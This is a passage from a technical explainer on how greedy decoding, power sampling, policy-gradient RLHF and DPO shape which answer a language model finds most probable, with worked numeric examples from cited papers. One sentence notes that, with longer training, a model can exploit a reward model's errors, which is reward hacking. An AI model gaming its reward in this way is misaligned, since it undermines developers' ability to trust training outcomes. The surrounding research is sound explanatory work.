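|---|---|---|
| X1 | 21.4% | 15% |
| X2, X3, X4, X5 | 14.3% each | 10% each |
| Y1 (preferred) | 14.3% | 40% |
| Y2 | 7.1% | 5% |
| All answers starting with X | 78.6% | 55% |
| All answers starting with Y | 21.4% | 45% |

Training has raised the probability of the preferred answer from 14% to 40%, and it is now the most probable answer by a wide margin. But answers starting with X have a total probability of 55%, while those starting with Y, including the preferred answer, have 45%, so greedy decoding picks X. It then picks the most likely ending and returns X1, which has a probability of 15%. Greedy decoding doesn't go back and change its first token when every ending turns out to be improbable.

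The preferred answer becomes the most probable whole answer once $\beta$ drops below 3.42, but greedy decoding doesn't return it until $\beta$ is below 0.86. Between those values, the model never produces its most probable answer at temperature zero.

Beam search can avoid this error by keeping the $k$ most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. With $k=2$ it would keep both X and Y and find Y1, though on longer answers it too can discard the opening of the most probable one. Aboulalaâ reports that, as of 2026, conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search because it does badly on open-ended text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still lists greedy decoding as widely used and gives Google's Gemini report as an example.

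### Answers and their wordings

Whether greedy decoding made a mistake in the tree depends on what the strings mean. If X1 to X5 all express the same answer, that answer has a total probability of 55%, and greedy decoding has returned the most probable answer. The mode, Y1, would then express a less probable one.

Greedy decoding combines the probability of different wordings of an answer only when they share an opening. Suppose a model gives 20% each to "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and 40% to "Sydney". The answer Canberra has 60% of the probability in total, but if each string begins with a different token, "Sydney" is both the most probable string and the greedy output.

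Preference training has to overcome this split as well as any bias in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same total probability, but one has a single wording and the other has $n$ equally likely wordings. Each of the $n$ wordings then starts out $1/n$ as probable as the single wording. At the optimum, one of them becomes more probable than the single wording only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta\log n$. With 20 wordings and $\beta=0.1$, that is a reward gap of 0.3, or about a 57% majority. A paragraph can have far more paraphrases than that, and the necessary gap grows with the logarithm of their number.

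Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice tests in which the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but it competes for probability with the unlisted answer "Bathtub". Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

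Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability the model gives it after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that rare phrasings aren't penalised for being rare. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33% to 58%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier half of ARC, another science test. These changes in accuracy don't measure how much competition there was.

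*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to bound the effect of surface-form competition. If the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, all other strings together have 0.10. Even if every one of them were a synonym of the runner-up, its total would be only 0.45, so competition can't have changed the outcome. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of questions on any of their three datasets. Surface-form competition is therefore a minor problem for a model choosing from a printed list, but most of what people ask chat models has no such list.

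Majority voting is the more general remedy. Its best-known form, self-consistency, samples several complete responses, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. Each wording is sampled in proportion to its probability, and counting by final answer combines the wordings that give the same answer. In the Canberra example, the greedy output is always wrong, while a single sample is right 60% of the time and a majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time.

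Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight responses per problem at $T=1$ from three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with taking the first response, voting raised scores on a mathematics benchmark and a physics benchmark for all three models, by between 3.5 and 12.7 percentage points. (They didn't compare voting with greedy decoding, which would be a harder baseline.)

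Voting finds the model's most probable answer, which can be wrong. If each response had a 40% chance of being Canberra and a 60% chance of being a single rival, Canberra would win a vote among nine responses only 27% of the time. Voting also needs a way to decide when two responses agree, which is easy for a number but hard for advice or an essay, where two responses can agree on the facts and differ in everything else a rater would care about.

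### Whether the mode is worth finding

Research on machine translation suggests that replacing greedy decoding with a search that finds the mode, the single most probable output, could make the results worse. In 2019 Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively for the mode of a translation model and found that it was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences in an English-to-German test. Eikema and Aziz argued in 2020 that the mode is a poor guide to what such a model has learned, since it holds so little of the total probability.

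Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters. The search is possible because adding a token can only lower an answer's probability. Once the search has found one complete answer, it can discard every less probable partial answer and all its continuations. They ran the search on a translation model, a story-completion model and three versions of Meta's LLaMA-7B, using 1,000 instructions from a public dataset for the LLaMA models.

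| Model | Task | Prompts with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 (345M), fine-tuned | Completing short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, base model | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (instruction-tuned LLaMA) | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco (chat-tuned LLaMA) | Following instructions | 7.7% |

Instruction tuning helped a lot but didn't solve the problem. For another 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. The other non-empty modes were often good. The prompts with empty modes tended to be open-ended, while most of the base model's non-empty modes were answers to factual questions that have a single right answer.

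Yoshida and colleagues argue that a model's most probable output, or mode, can be bad even if the model is good. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples is replaced by one of 10 junk outputs. Each good translation then has a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each junk output has $\epsilon/10$, so the mode is a good translation as long as less than a third of the data is junk. But if a scientific abstract could be written in $2^{100}$ equally good ways, a junk output becomes the mode once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $8\times10^{-30}$. A perfect model of that data would still almost never produce junk when sampled if $\epsilon$ is small, even though its most probable output is junk.

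Another kind of noise makes the mode better than the samples. If one word in ten is misspelled in a corpus of 100-word stories, a model that matches the corpus makes about 10 errors per story, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. But there are many ways to misspell a word, so each correct spelling is more probable than any particular misspelling, and the mode has no errors.

This argument explains the pattern in the table better than the idea that high-probability text is inherently bad. Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length of the translation and story models at up to 12 tokens and found that the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence. They couldn't run the same search at realistic lengths, where repetition might be a bigger problem.

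Greedy decoding avoids most of these failures. It returns an empty answer only if the end marker is the most probable first token. An empty answer with a probability of one in ten thousand can be a model's most probable answer if each good answer is far less likely, but at that probability the end marker would almost never be the most probable first token.

Alpaca and Guanaco learned from demonstrations without preference training, so their figures don't carry over directly to RLHF models. The optimum from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the reward gap RLHF would need. Suppose the reference model gives an empty reply a log-probability of about −9 nats (one in ten thousand) and a good 200-token reply −100 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the good reply needs a reward advantage of 9.1 to become more probable, which corresponds to 99.99% of people preferring it. People surely do prefer an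 answer to a blank by about that much, but a reward model trained on few blanks may not assign so large a gap. At $\beta=0.01$, an advantage of 0.91 would be enough.

### Cooling tokens and sharpening answers

Cooling whole answers, as in the previous section, raises each answer's probability to the power $\alpha=1/T$ and normalises once at the end. The result, called the power distribution, concentrates on the most probable answer as $\alpha$ grows. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that sampling each token at temperature $1/\alpha$ does the same thing. To weight each possible next token, the power distribution raises the probability of every complete answer that continues with that token to the power $\alpha$ and then adds the results, whereas token-level cooling adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power $\alpha$.

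In the tree, the two methods go in opposite directions:

| Setting | Chance of Y1, cooling each token | Chance of Y1, sharpening whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, α = 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| T = 0.5, α = 2 | 39.5% | 71.1% |
| T = 0.25, α = 4 | 30.9% | 96.6% |
| T → 0, α → ∞ | 0% | 100% |

The exact size of the disagreement comes from Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. For two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$, the odds under the power distribution equal the odds under token-level cooling times

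$$\exp\big((1-\alpha)(H_\alpha(a)-H_\alpha(b))\big)$$

where $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the continuations of a token. In the tree at $\alpha=2$ the entropy is 1.58 after X and 0.22 after Y, which multiplies the odds of X by 0.26 and turns a 60% preference for X into a 72% preference for Y. The power distribution favours tokens after which the model is fairly sure how to go on.

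Tomihari and Sato also show that the power distribution is the optimum of the RLHF objective when an answer's reward is its own log-probability under the reference model, with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$. Training with that reward uses no human feedback and only sharpens the reference model's existing distribution.

The normaliser of the power distribution is as infeasible to compute as $Z$, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. They repeatedly rewrite an answer from a random point onward and accept or reject the new version according to its probability, which requires generating almost nine times the usual number of tokens. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, from 49.8% to 70.6%. Lowering the temperature for each token raised it to 62.8%, and reinforcement learning on similar problems raised it to 74.0%.

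The same experiments included AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges chat responses against a baseline. This is closer to human preference than a mathematics test is. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate was 7.1% without sharpening, 5.3% with token-level cooling and 8.6% with power sampling. The instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini did slightly better with token-level cooling (18.2%) than with power sampling (17.7%).

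Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that such gains come from the power distribution. They examined several samplers, including the one from *Power-SMC* (2026), which extends many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly resamples the promising ones. When they tested it, 64 partial answers descended from only six distinct beginnings, and the results hardly changed with $\alpha$. Generating several answers at low temperature and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token did about as well in many cases.

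To test the power distribution as a target, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it at $\alpha=4$. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% with token-level cooling. The base version began giving answers that were much too short, because short answers tend to be more probable. The samplers had avoided this failure because they never got close to the power distribution. Older translation models had the same problem, and here too instruction tuning prevented it.

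Sharpening whole answers can also undo the benefit of majority voting. In the Canberra example, squaring the probabilities gives each correct wording a weight of 0.04 and "Sydney" a weight of 0.16. Canberra's share falls from 60% to 43%, so the majority answer changes to Sydney.

Yang and colleagues found this in practice when they reweighted their eight samples as the power distribution would at $\alpha=4$. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, in the worst case from 34.1% to 15.7%. In one setting they examined closely, the average probability of a correct answer rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the strongest wrong answer gained more. These results are a good reason to check whether a method makes the string or the answer more probable before expecting it to help.

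### When the difference disappears

One-token answers have no continuations, so neither gap can arise. A yes-or-no reply or a multiple-choice letter comes close to this case if the model stops there. A letter that follows a paragraph of reasoning is a different case, because the earlier tokens affect which letter is most probable.

For longer answers, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the condition under which the two kinds of sharpening agree at a given $\alpha$. Token-level cooling divides each step by a normaliser that depends on the text so far. The condition is that the product of these normalisers is the same for every possible answer. Real models don't satisfy this exactly, but they get close when nearly every step has one overwhelmingly likely token.

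If one complete answer has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding always returns it, because at every step that answer's next token has more than half of the remaining probability. An answer doesn't always need that much, since in the tree greedy decoding finds Y1 once Y1's probability passes 45%.

A long answer can have a probability above 50% only if its tokens are nearly certain. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of about 13%. To reach 50%, the tokens need to average about 99.65%. Training can concentrate a model's probability this much, particularly with a small $\beta$, and greedy decoding then reliably returns the most probable answer, whether or not people prefer it.

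## What reinforcement learning does to the peak during training

RLHF would reach the tilted distribution with a perfect optimiser and unlimited time. Real training stops after a limited number of small steps towards it. The most likely answer at that point depends on how fast each answer gains probability, and the answer people like best can gain slowly if the starting model rarely writes it.

### One update

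Most RLHF algorithms are policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training). A single on-policy update has four steps:

1. The model samples one or more answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, such as the average score of the batch. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

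In REINFORCE, the simplest version, sampling an answer $y$ changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ is the baseline and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. PPO gets several updates out of each sample and limits how much they can change the answer's probability. GRPO and RLOO calculate the baseline from several answers to the same prompt.

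Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise without changing the average update. Because probabilities add up to one, the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own samples, and they still do when multiplied by a constant baseline.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so in this basic version every token gets the same advantage. If a good answer contains one clumsy sentence, the update reinforces that sentence too, and only further samples can correct it.

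At the first step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the KL penalty subtracts nothing from any answer's reward. The first update is therefore the same for any value of $\beta$.

### Average reward and the greedy answer

Apart from the penalty, these updates are meant to increase the average reward of sampled answers, in which the greedy answer counts only in proportion to how often the model samples it. Maximising the greedy answer's reward directly would be difficult, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the top token at any step. The gradient of the greedy reward is then zero until a top token changes and the reward jumps.

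Take the three answers A, B and C from before, with starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, $\ln 3$ and $\ln 9$. Suppose that each answer has its own score, which training can adjust freely. For this case *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the gradient of the average reward with respect to the score $z_i$ of answer $i$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

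Here $p_i$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward, which starts at 0.38.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.10 | +0.71 | +0.18 |
| C | 0.05 | 2.20 | +1.81 | +0.09 |

C's advantage is two and a half times B's, but the model samples B five times as often, so B's score rises twice as fast as C's, and its probability rises about seven times as fast.

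Following the exact gradient in steps of size 0.1, with no KL penalty, gives these probabilities:

| Step | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 11% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 25% | 1.27 |
| 150 | 4% | 20% | 76% | 1.89 |

B becomes the most likely answer after about 20 steps, replacing A, and C replaces B after about 120. If training stops between those points, temperature zero returns B, even though the average reward rises from 0.66 to 1.50 over that interval. A developer watching the reward curve would see steady progress but couldn't tell from it that C, the best-liked answer, was still only the second or third most likely.

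The formula implies that when two answers $i$ and $j$ have the same probability $p$, the gap between their scores changes at the rate $p(r_i-r_j)$, so the one with the higher reward becomes more likely. If each answer's score can change independently and updates are exact, the reward of the most likely answer may therefore rise slowly but never falls. With a KL penalty, the same holds for $r+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of the reward. Real training lacks this guarantee because it uses noisy samples and a network whose parameters affect many answers at once.

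### Answers the model never samples

The exact gradient averages over all possible answers, but a real update uses only a few samples. In eight samples from the starting model, C is absent 66% of the time, since $0.95^8\approx 0.66$. About 6% of the time, all eight samples are A, so they have the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

When the baseline is the batch average, a batch without C leaves C's score unchanged. If that batch contains both A and B, it raises B's score and so widens B's lead over C. When C appears, its large advantage raises its score sharply. On average, these updates match the exact gradient, but C's score rises in rare jumps, and a short run may include few of them. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing C at least once, and about three million for an answer with a probability of one in a million.

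Most long answers are far rarer than that, and the model would learn almost nothing if each one needed its own samples. It learns because answers share parameters. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give the first-order effect of an update on one answer, $y'$, on the log-probability of another, $y$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\approx\eta\,A(y')\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y')$$

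$A(y')$ is the advantage of the sampled answer. Rewarding $y'$ also makes $y$ more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite ones. Huang and colleagues measured these products on correct solutions to competition problems. The products were strongly positive for solutions that used the same method, and weak or negative for solutions that used different methods. Rewarding similar answers can therefore make an unsampled answer more likely, but a preferred answer that is unlike anything the model currently writes gains little probability and may lose some.

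### Rewards that hardly vary

Sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem if all the likely ones are about equally bad. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that a prompt's expected gradient has a size of at most

$$6\,L\,\gamma\cdot \mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the scores are to the parameters, and $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. A model that writes uniformly poor answers gets almost no signal, just like one that writes uniformly good ones.

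To separate this effect from bad luck in sampling, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the exact gradient. For some inputs, they chose a correct label that the starting model had learned to treat as very unlikely. Even with the exact gradient, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in reasonable time, whereas supervised training on the correct labels reached one quickly. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the time until the correct label becomes the most probable grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$ under reinforcement learning, but only as $\ln(1/\mathrm{SD})$ under supervised training, where SD is the starting standard deviation. With an SD of 0.01, those expressions are 10,000 and 4.6, before constants.

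Results on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, give a good reason for the supervised stage that comes before RLHF. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or a bonus for varied output didn't help, but a little supervision did. After supervised training with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised stage. However, the models were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

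*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to RLHF. Developers commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers the way people would. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are, so a reward model could rank C above B above A every time and still make training slow. If all the rewards in the three-answer example were a tenth as large, each crossing would take ten times as many steps, and B would pass A only after about 200. Rescaling the rewards would fix that case, but not one where the reward model gives widely different rewards to unlikely answers and nearly equal rewards to likely ones.

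In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against several reward models and used another, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. One of the reward models was a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings, and so perfect accuracy, but smaller gaps between scores. Training against it raised the ArmoRM score significantly more slowly than training against reward models that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the model's own answers correctly. After one epoch (a pass through the training prompts), the increase in ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the model's own answers. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to show that an accurate reward model can produce slow improvement, so the negative sign shouldn't be given much weight.

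In the first couple of epochs, training on some inaccurate reward models even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training this advantage disappeared, and ArmoRM's score could fall as the model exploited the reward models' errors. Because of this risk, developers usually run policy-gradient training for only a few epochs (Razin and colleagues ran six). Stopping early is sensible, but training may then end before a rare, well-liked answer becomes the most likely one.

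### Why likely answers pull ahead

From the same gradient, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gets a rule for how the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes over training time $t$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the likelier one gets the larger update and its lead grows. An "outcome" here can be an answer that the model can reach in several ways. In one experiment, 35 paths through a grid led to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. GRPO found both goals early on, but ended up sending nearly all its samples to the goal with 35 paths. An answer with many wordings might have the same advantage over one with few.

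According to the paper, one outcome always takes over, and it is the one with the largest product of probability and advantage at the start. The second claim is not true in general. In the three-answer example, B starts with the largest product, but C takes over because B's advantage turns negative once the average reward passes $\ln 3$. When the top outcomes have equal rewards, the more likely one does keep gaining, but its lead grows more and more slowly, not exponentially as the paper suggests, because its advantage shrinks as the worse outcomes disappear. The rule also doesn't cover training with a KL penalty, where the optimum keeps the reference model's probability ratio between equally rewarded answers.

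The evidence on language models comes from training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. In the paper's experiments, Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, was trained on puzzles with many valid solutions. Models trained with GRPO and a KL penalty produced 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid solutions on three kinds of puzzle. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. Human preferences seldom produce exact ties, so the effect may not be the same size in RLHF, but the feedback loop doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

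*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an online post, works through an even smaller example. A model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Both start at 50%, and the baseline for each update is the previous reward. Sampling "wedding", "party", "party" and "wedding", in that order, raises the probability of "wedding" to 73%, 82%, 82% and 88%. The probability can keep rising forever, because "wedding" has a positive advantage each time it follows "party".

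Commenters objected that the swinging baseline was a product of the chosen learning rate and that the real problem was exploration. The gradient formula supports them on the baseline, because even with the true average as the baseline, "wedding" has a positive advantage as long as "party" has any probability at all. Its score therefore rises without limit unless a KL penalty stops it. Greedy decoding gives the same result either way, because "wedding" is the most likely choice after the first update. The post's author later came to think that RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse than he had believed.

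### When the model cannot represent the optimum

So far the model could represent any distribution over answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers models that can't, using verifiable rewards of 1 or 0. As $\beta$ shrinks, the unrestricted optimum approaches the starting model with its invalid answers removed. A model that can't represent this distribution has to trade valid answers against closeness to the starting model, and a small $\beta$ strongly favours valid answers. At $\beta=0.01$, one extra percentage point of valid answers offsets one nat of KL divergence. The objective then favours a model that reliably repeats one valid answer over a more varied model that sometimes gives invalid ones.

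Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possibilities, but the model's choice of last token can depend only on the middle one. At $\beta=0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on one of them, 000. Without this restriction on the model, the optimum would give about half of the probability to the six valid sequences with mixed tokens. At small $\beta$, training with exact gradients collapsed even when the model could represent the optimum, so the optimization path causes part of the problem.

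Dymetman calls the link between small $\beta$ and collapse a qualitative prediction and offers no proof that it happens in large models. Collapse onto a single valid answer is fine for someone who wants one correct solution. But when human preferences are graded, the same trade-off could make an answer the model can repeat reliably more likely than one people prefer but the model can't produce consistently.

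Huang and colleagues report a worse failure, again with verifiable rewards. In two model families, accuracy on competition mathematics rose and then dropped abruptly under all five training recipes they tried, including one with a KL penalty. They attribute the drop to the model concentrating on a single solution strategy during training, and prove that no fixed penalty can always prevent this. That result also follows from the tilted distribution, because its probability ratios grow exponentially with reward gaps.

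### Pushing answers down as well as up

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) treated fast concentration as a strength and studied why some methods move probability to preferred answers faster than others. They compared methods on small artificial problems and full language models, and found that two things helped: on-policy sampling, which draws training answers from the model as it changes, and a "negative gradient", an update that lowers the probability of bad answers. PPO and REINFORCE have both, since they sample on-policy and give below-average answers a negative advantage. DPO has the negative gradient but, in its basic form, no on-policy sampling.

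Maximum-likelihood training on preferred answers can leave a less preferred answer as the most likely one. Suppose a developer draws pairs of different answers from the starting model in the three-answer example, has people choose between them, and trains the model to imitate the winners. B wins 60% of these comparisons and A wins 21%. C wins only 18% because it rarely appears in a pair. The trained model approaches those percentages and stays there, with B as the most likely answer, however long training continues. Policy-gradient training would eventually make C the most likely answer.

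Tajwar and colleagues describe the difference in terms of KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, which spreads probability over everything in the data. On-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive methods minimise the reverse KL, which lets a model quickly concentrate probability on a subset of high-reward answers. These methods helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. When those answers were already likely, supervised training could do well.

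Later researchers have mostly followed the advice but raised concerns about its side effects. Developers adopted on-policy preference pairs in recipes such as Tülu 3. The collapse that Dymetman describes comes from the same tendency of the reverse KL to concentrate on a few answers. A negative gradient can also shift probability to unintended answers, particularly when the answer it pushes down is already unlikely. This shift, called the squeezing effect, is central to how DPO can fail.

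### Using the greedy answer as the baseline

Some methods do bring the greedy answer into training. Rennie and colleagues introduced self-critical sequence training in 2017 for models that write image captions. For each image, the model writes one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, and the greedy caption's reward serves as the baseline. ReMax, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the idea to RLHF, where it replaces the extra model that PPO needs to estimate expected reward. With $\hat y$ for the greedy answer, the advantage of a sampled answer is

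$$r(x,y)-r(x,\hat y)$$

The update therefore makes a sampled answer more likely if it scores higher than the model's current greedy answer, the one it gives at temperature zero, and less likely if it scores lower. In the three-answer example, the greedy answer is A at first, so the advantages are 0 for A, 1.10 for B and 2.20 for C. Once B becomes the greedy answer, they change to −1.10, 0 and 1.10.

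Subtracting the greedy answer's reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because that reward is the same whichever answer the model samples. The average update is therefore the same as before, even though the method looks like training for greedy decoding. If we multiply probabilities by advantages and allow for each update's effect on the other scores, we still get −0.27, +0.18 and +0.09. B still reaches the top long before C, and C still gains nothing directly from a batch that doesn't contain it. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the expected gradient is just as small as before.

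A greedy baseline therefore can't ensure that the preferred answer becomes the most likely one, or even that the next greedy answer is better than the last. It requires the developer to generate and score the greedy answer for every training prompt, and logging those scores shows how the output at temperature zero is changing. The average reward of sampled answers can hide these changes for a hundred steps at a time.

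## How direct preference optimisation can make the preferred answer less likely

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is meant to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, but its loss depends only on the gap between the two. The preferred answer can therefore lose probability while the loss steadily improves, an effect called likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other answers, which no labeller compared with the preferred one.

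### What the loss leaves open

The gap, or margin, is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Halving the probability of both answers leaves the margin unchanged, and so the loss too. Here are two invented results of training at $\beta=0.1$:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.693 |
| Model U | 40% | 4% | 56% | 0.616 |
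| Model V | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.616 |

Models U and V both make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, but the preferred answer's probability has doubled in U and halved in V. If a dataset covered every pair of answers with accurate vote shares, the loss would have a single optimum, the tilted distribution. Real datasets often have one pair per prompt, which leaves nearly all of that distribution undetermined.

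The parameters that the answers share decide whether training heads toward U or V. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO update moves the parameters in the direction $g_w-g_l$, so the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

and the margin changes in proportion to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The preferred answer falls when $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. That requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be the longer one. In other words, displacement comes from pairs in which the two answers are alike as far as the network is concerned.

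### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, large datasets or the supervised stage before DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested DPO with most of these factors removed. They asked models whether they would say certain statements, taken from a dataset about whether the ends justify the means. Each reply was a single token, such as "Yes" or "Never". After a brief supervised stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one preferred and one rejected token, at $\beta=0.1$. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per token pair and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

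The preferred token in every pair lost probability at some point. The last column of the table comes from the paper's lists of the tokens that gained the most probability.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Tokens that gained | Preferred token at step 100, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | up 0.18 |
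| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", then other forms of "no" | little or no gain |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | up 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" | up 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | little or no gain |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" | up 0.86 |

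Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The largest fall in the table, Llama-3-8B's from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign. Nearly all the probability went to "yes" in lower case, with or without a space before it, so greedy decoding would still return a yes.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. The fall was catastrophic for a while because probability moved to an answer with the opposite meaning. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. A developer who stopped at step 5 could have had a model that answered "Yes" at temperature zero, whereas by step 25 the model would usually have answered "no".

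The figures for the largest fall measure the biggest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, and often that probability rose steeply before the drop or recovered afterwards. For four of the six pairs, it ended well above where it started. The paper's formal definition of displacement compares the model before and after training, and by that standard at most the other two pairs would show displacement at step 100. The experiment still proves that the effect doesn't require long answers or a large dataset. It doesn't require the supervised stage either, since the same falls occurred without it.

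### Why "Yes" gains when "No" beats "Never"

The explanation lies in how a model computes its scores. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, the unembedding $W_v$, and the token's score is the inner product $W_v\cdot h$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Any other token $z$ then gains or loses according to

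$$W_z\cdot(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l})$$

Suppose each list has two numbers, and the first measures how strongly a word expresses negation. "Never" expresses it more strongly than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No", (−1, 1), lowers the first number. Suppose also that $h$ starts at (0.5, 2) and training adds this direction to it once.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
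| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | −1 | 74% | 12% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 16% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 88% |

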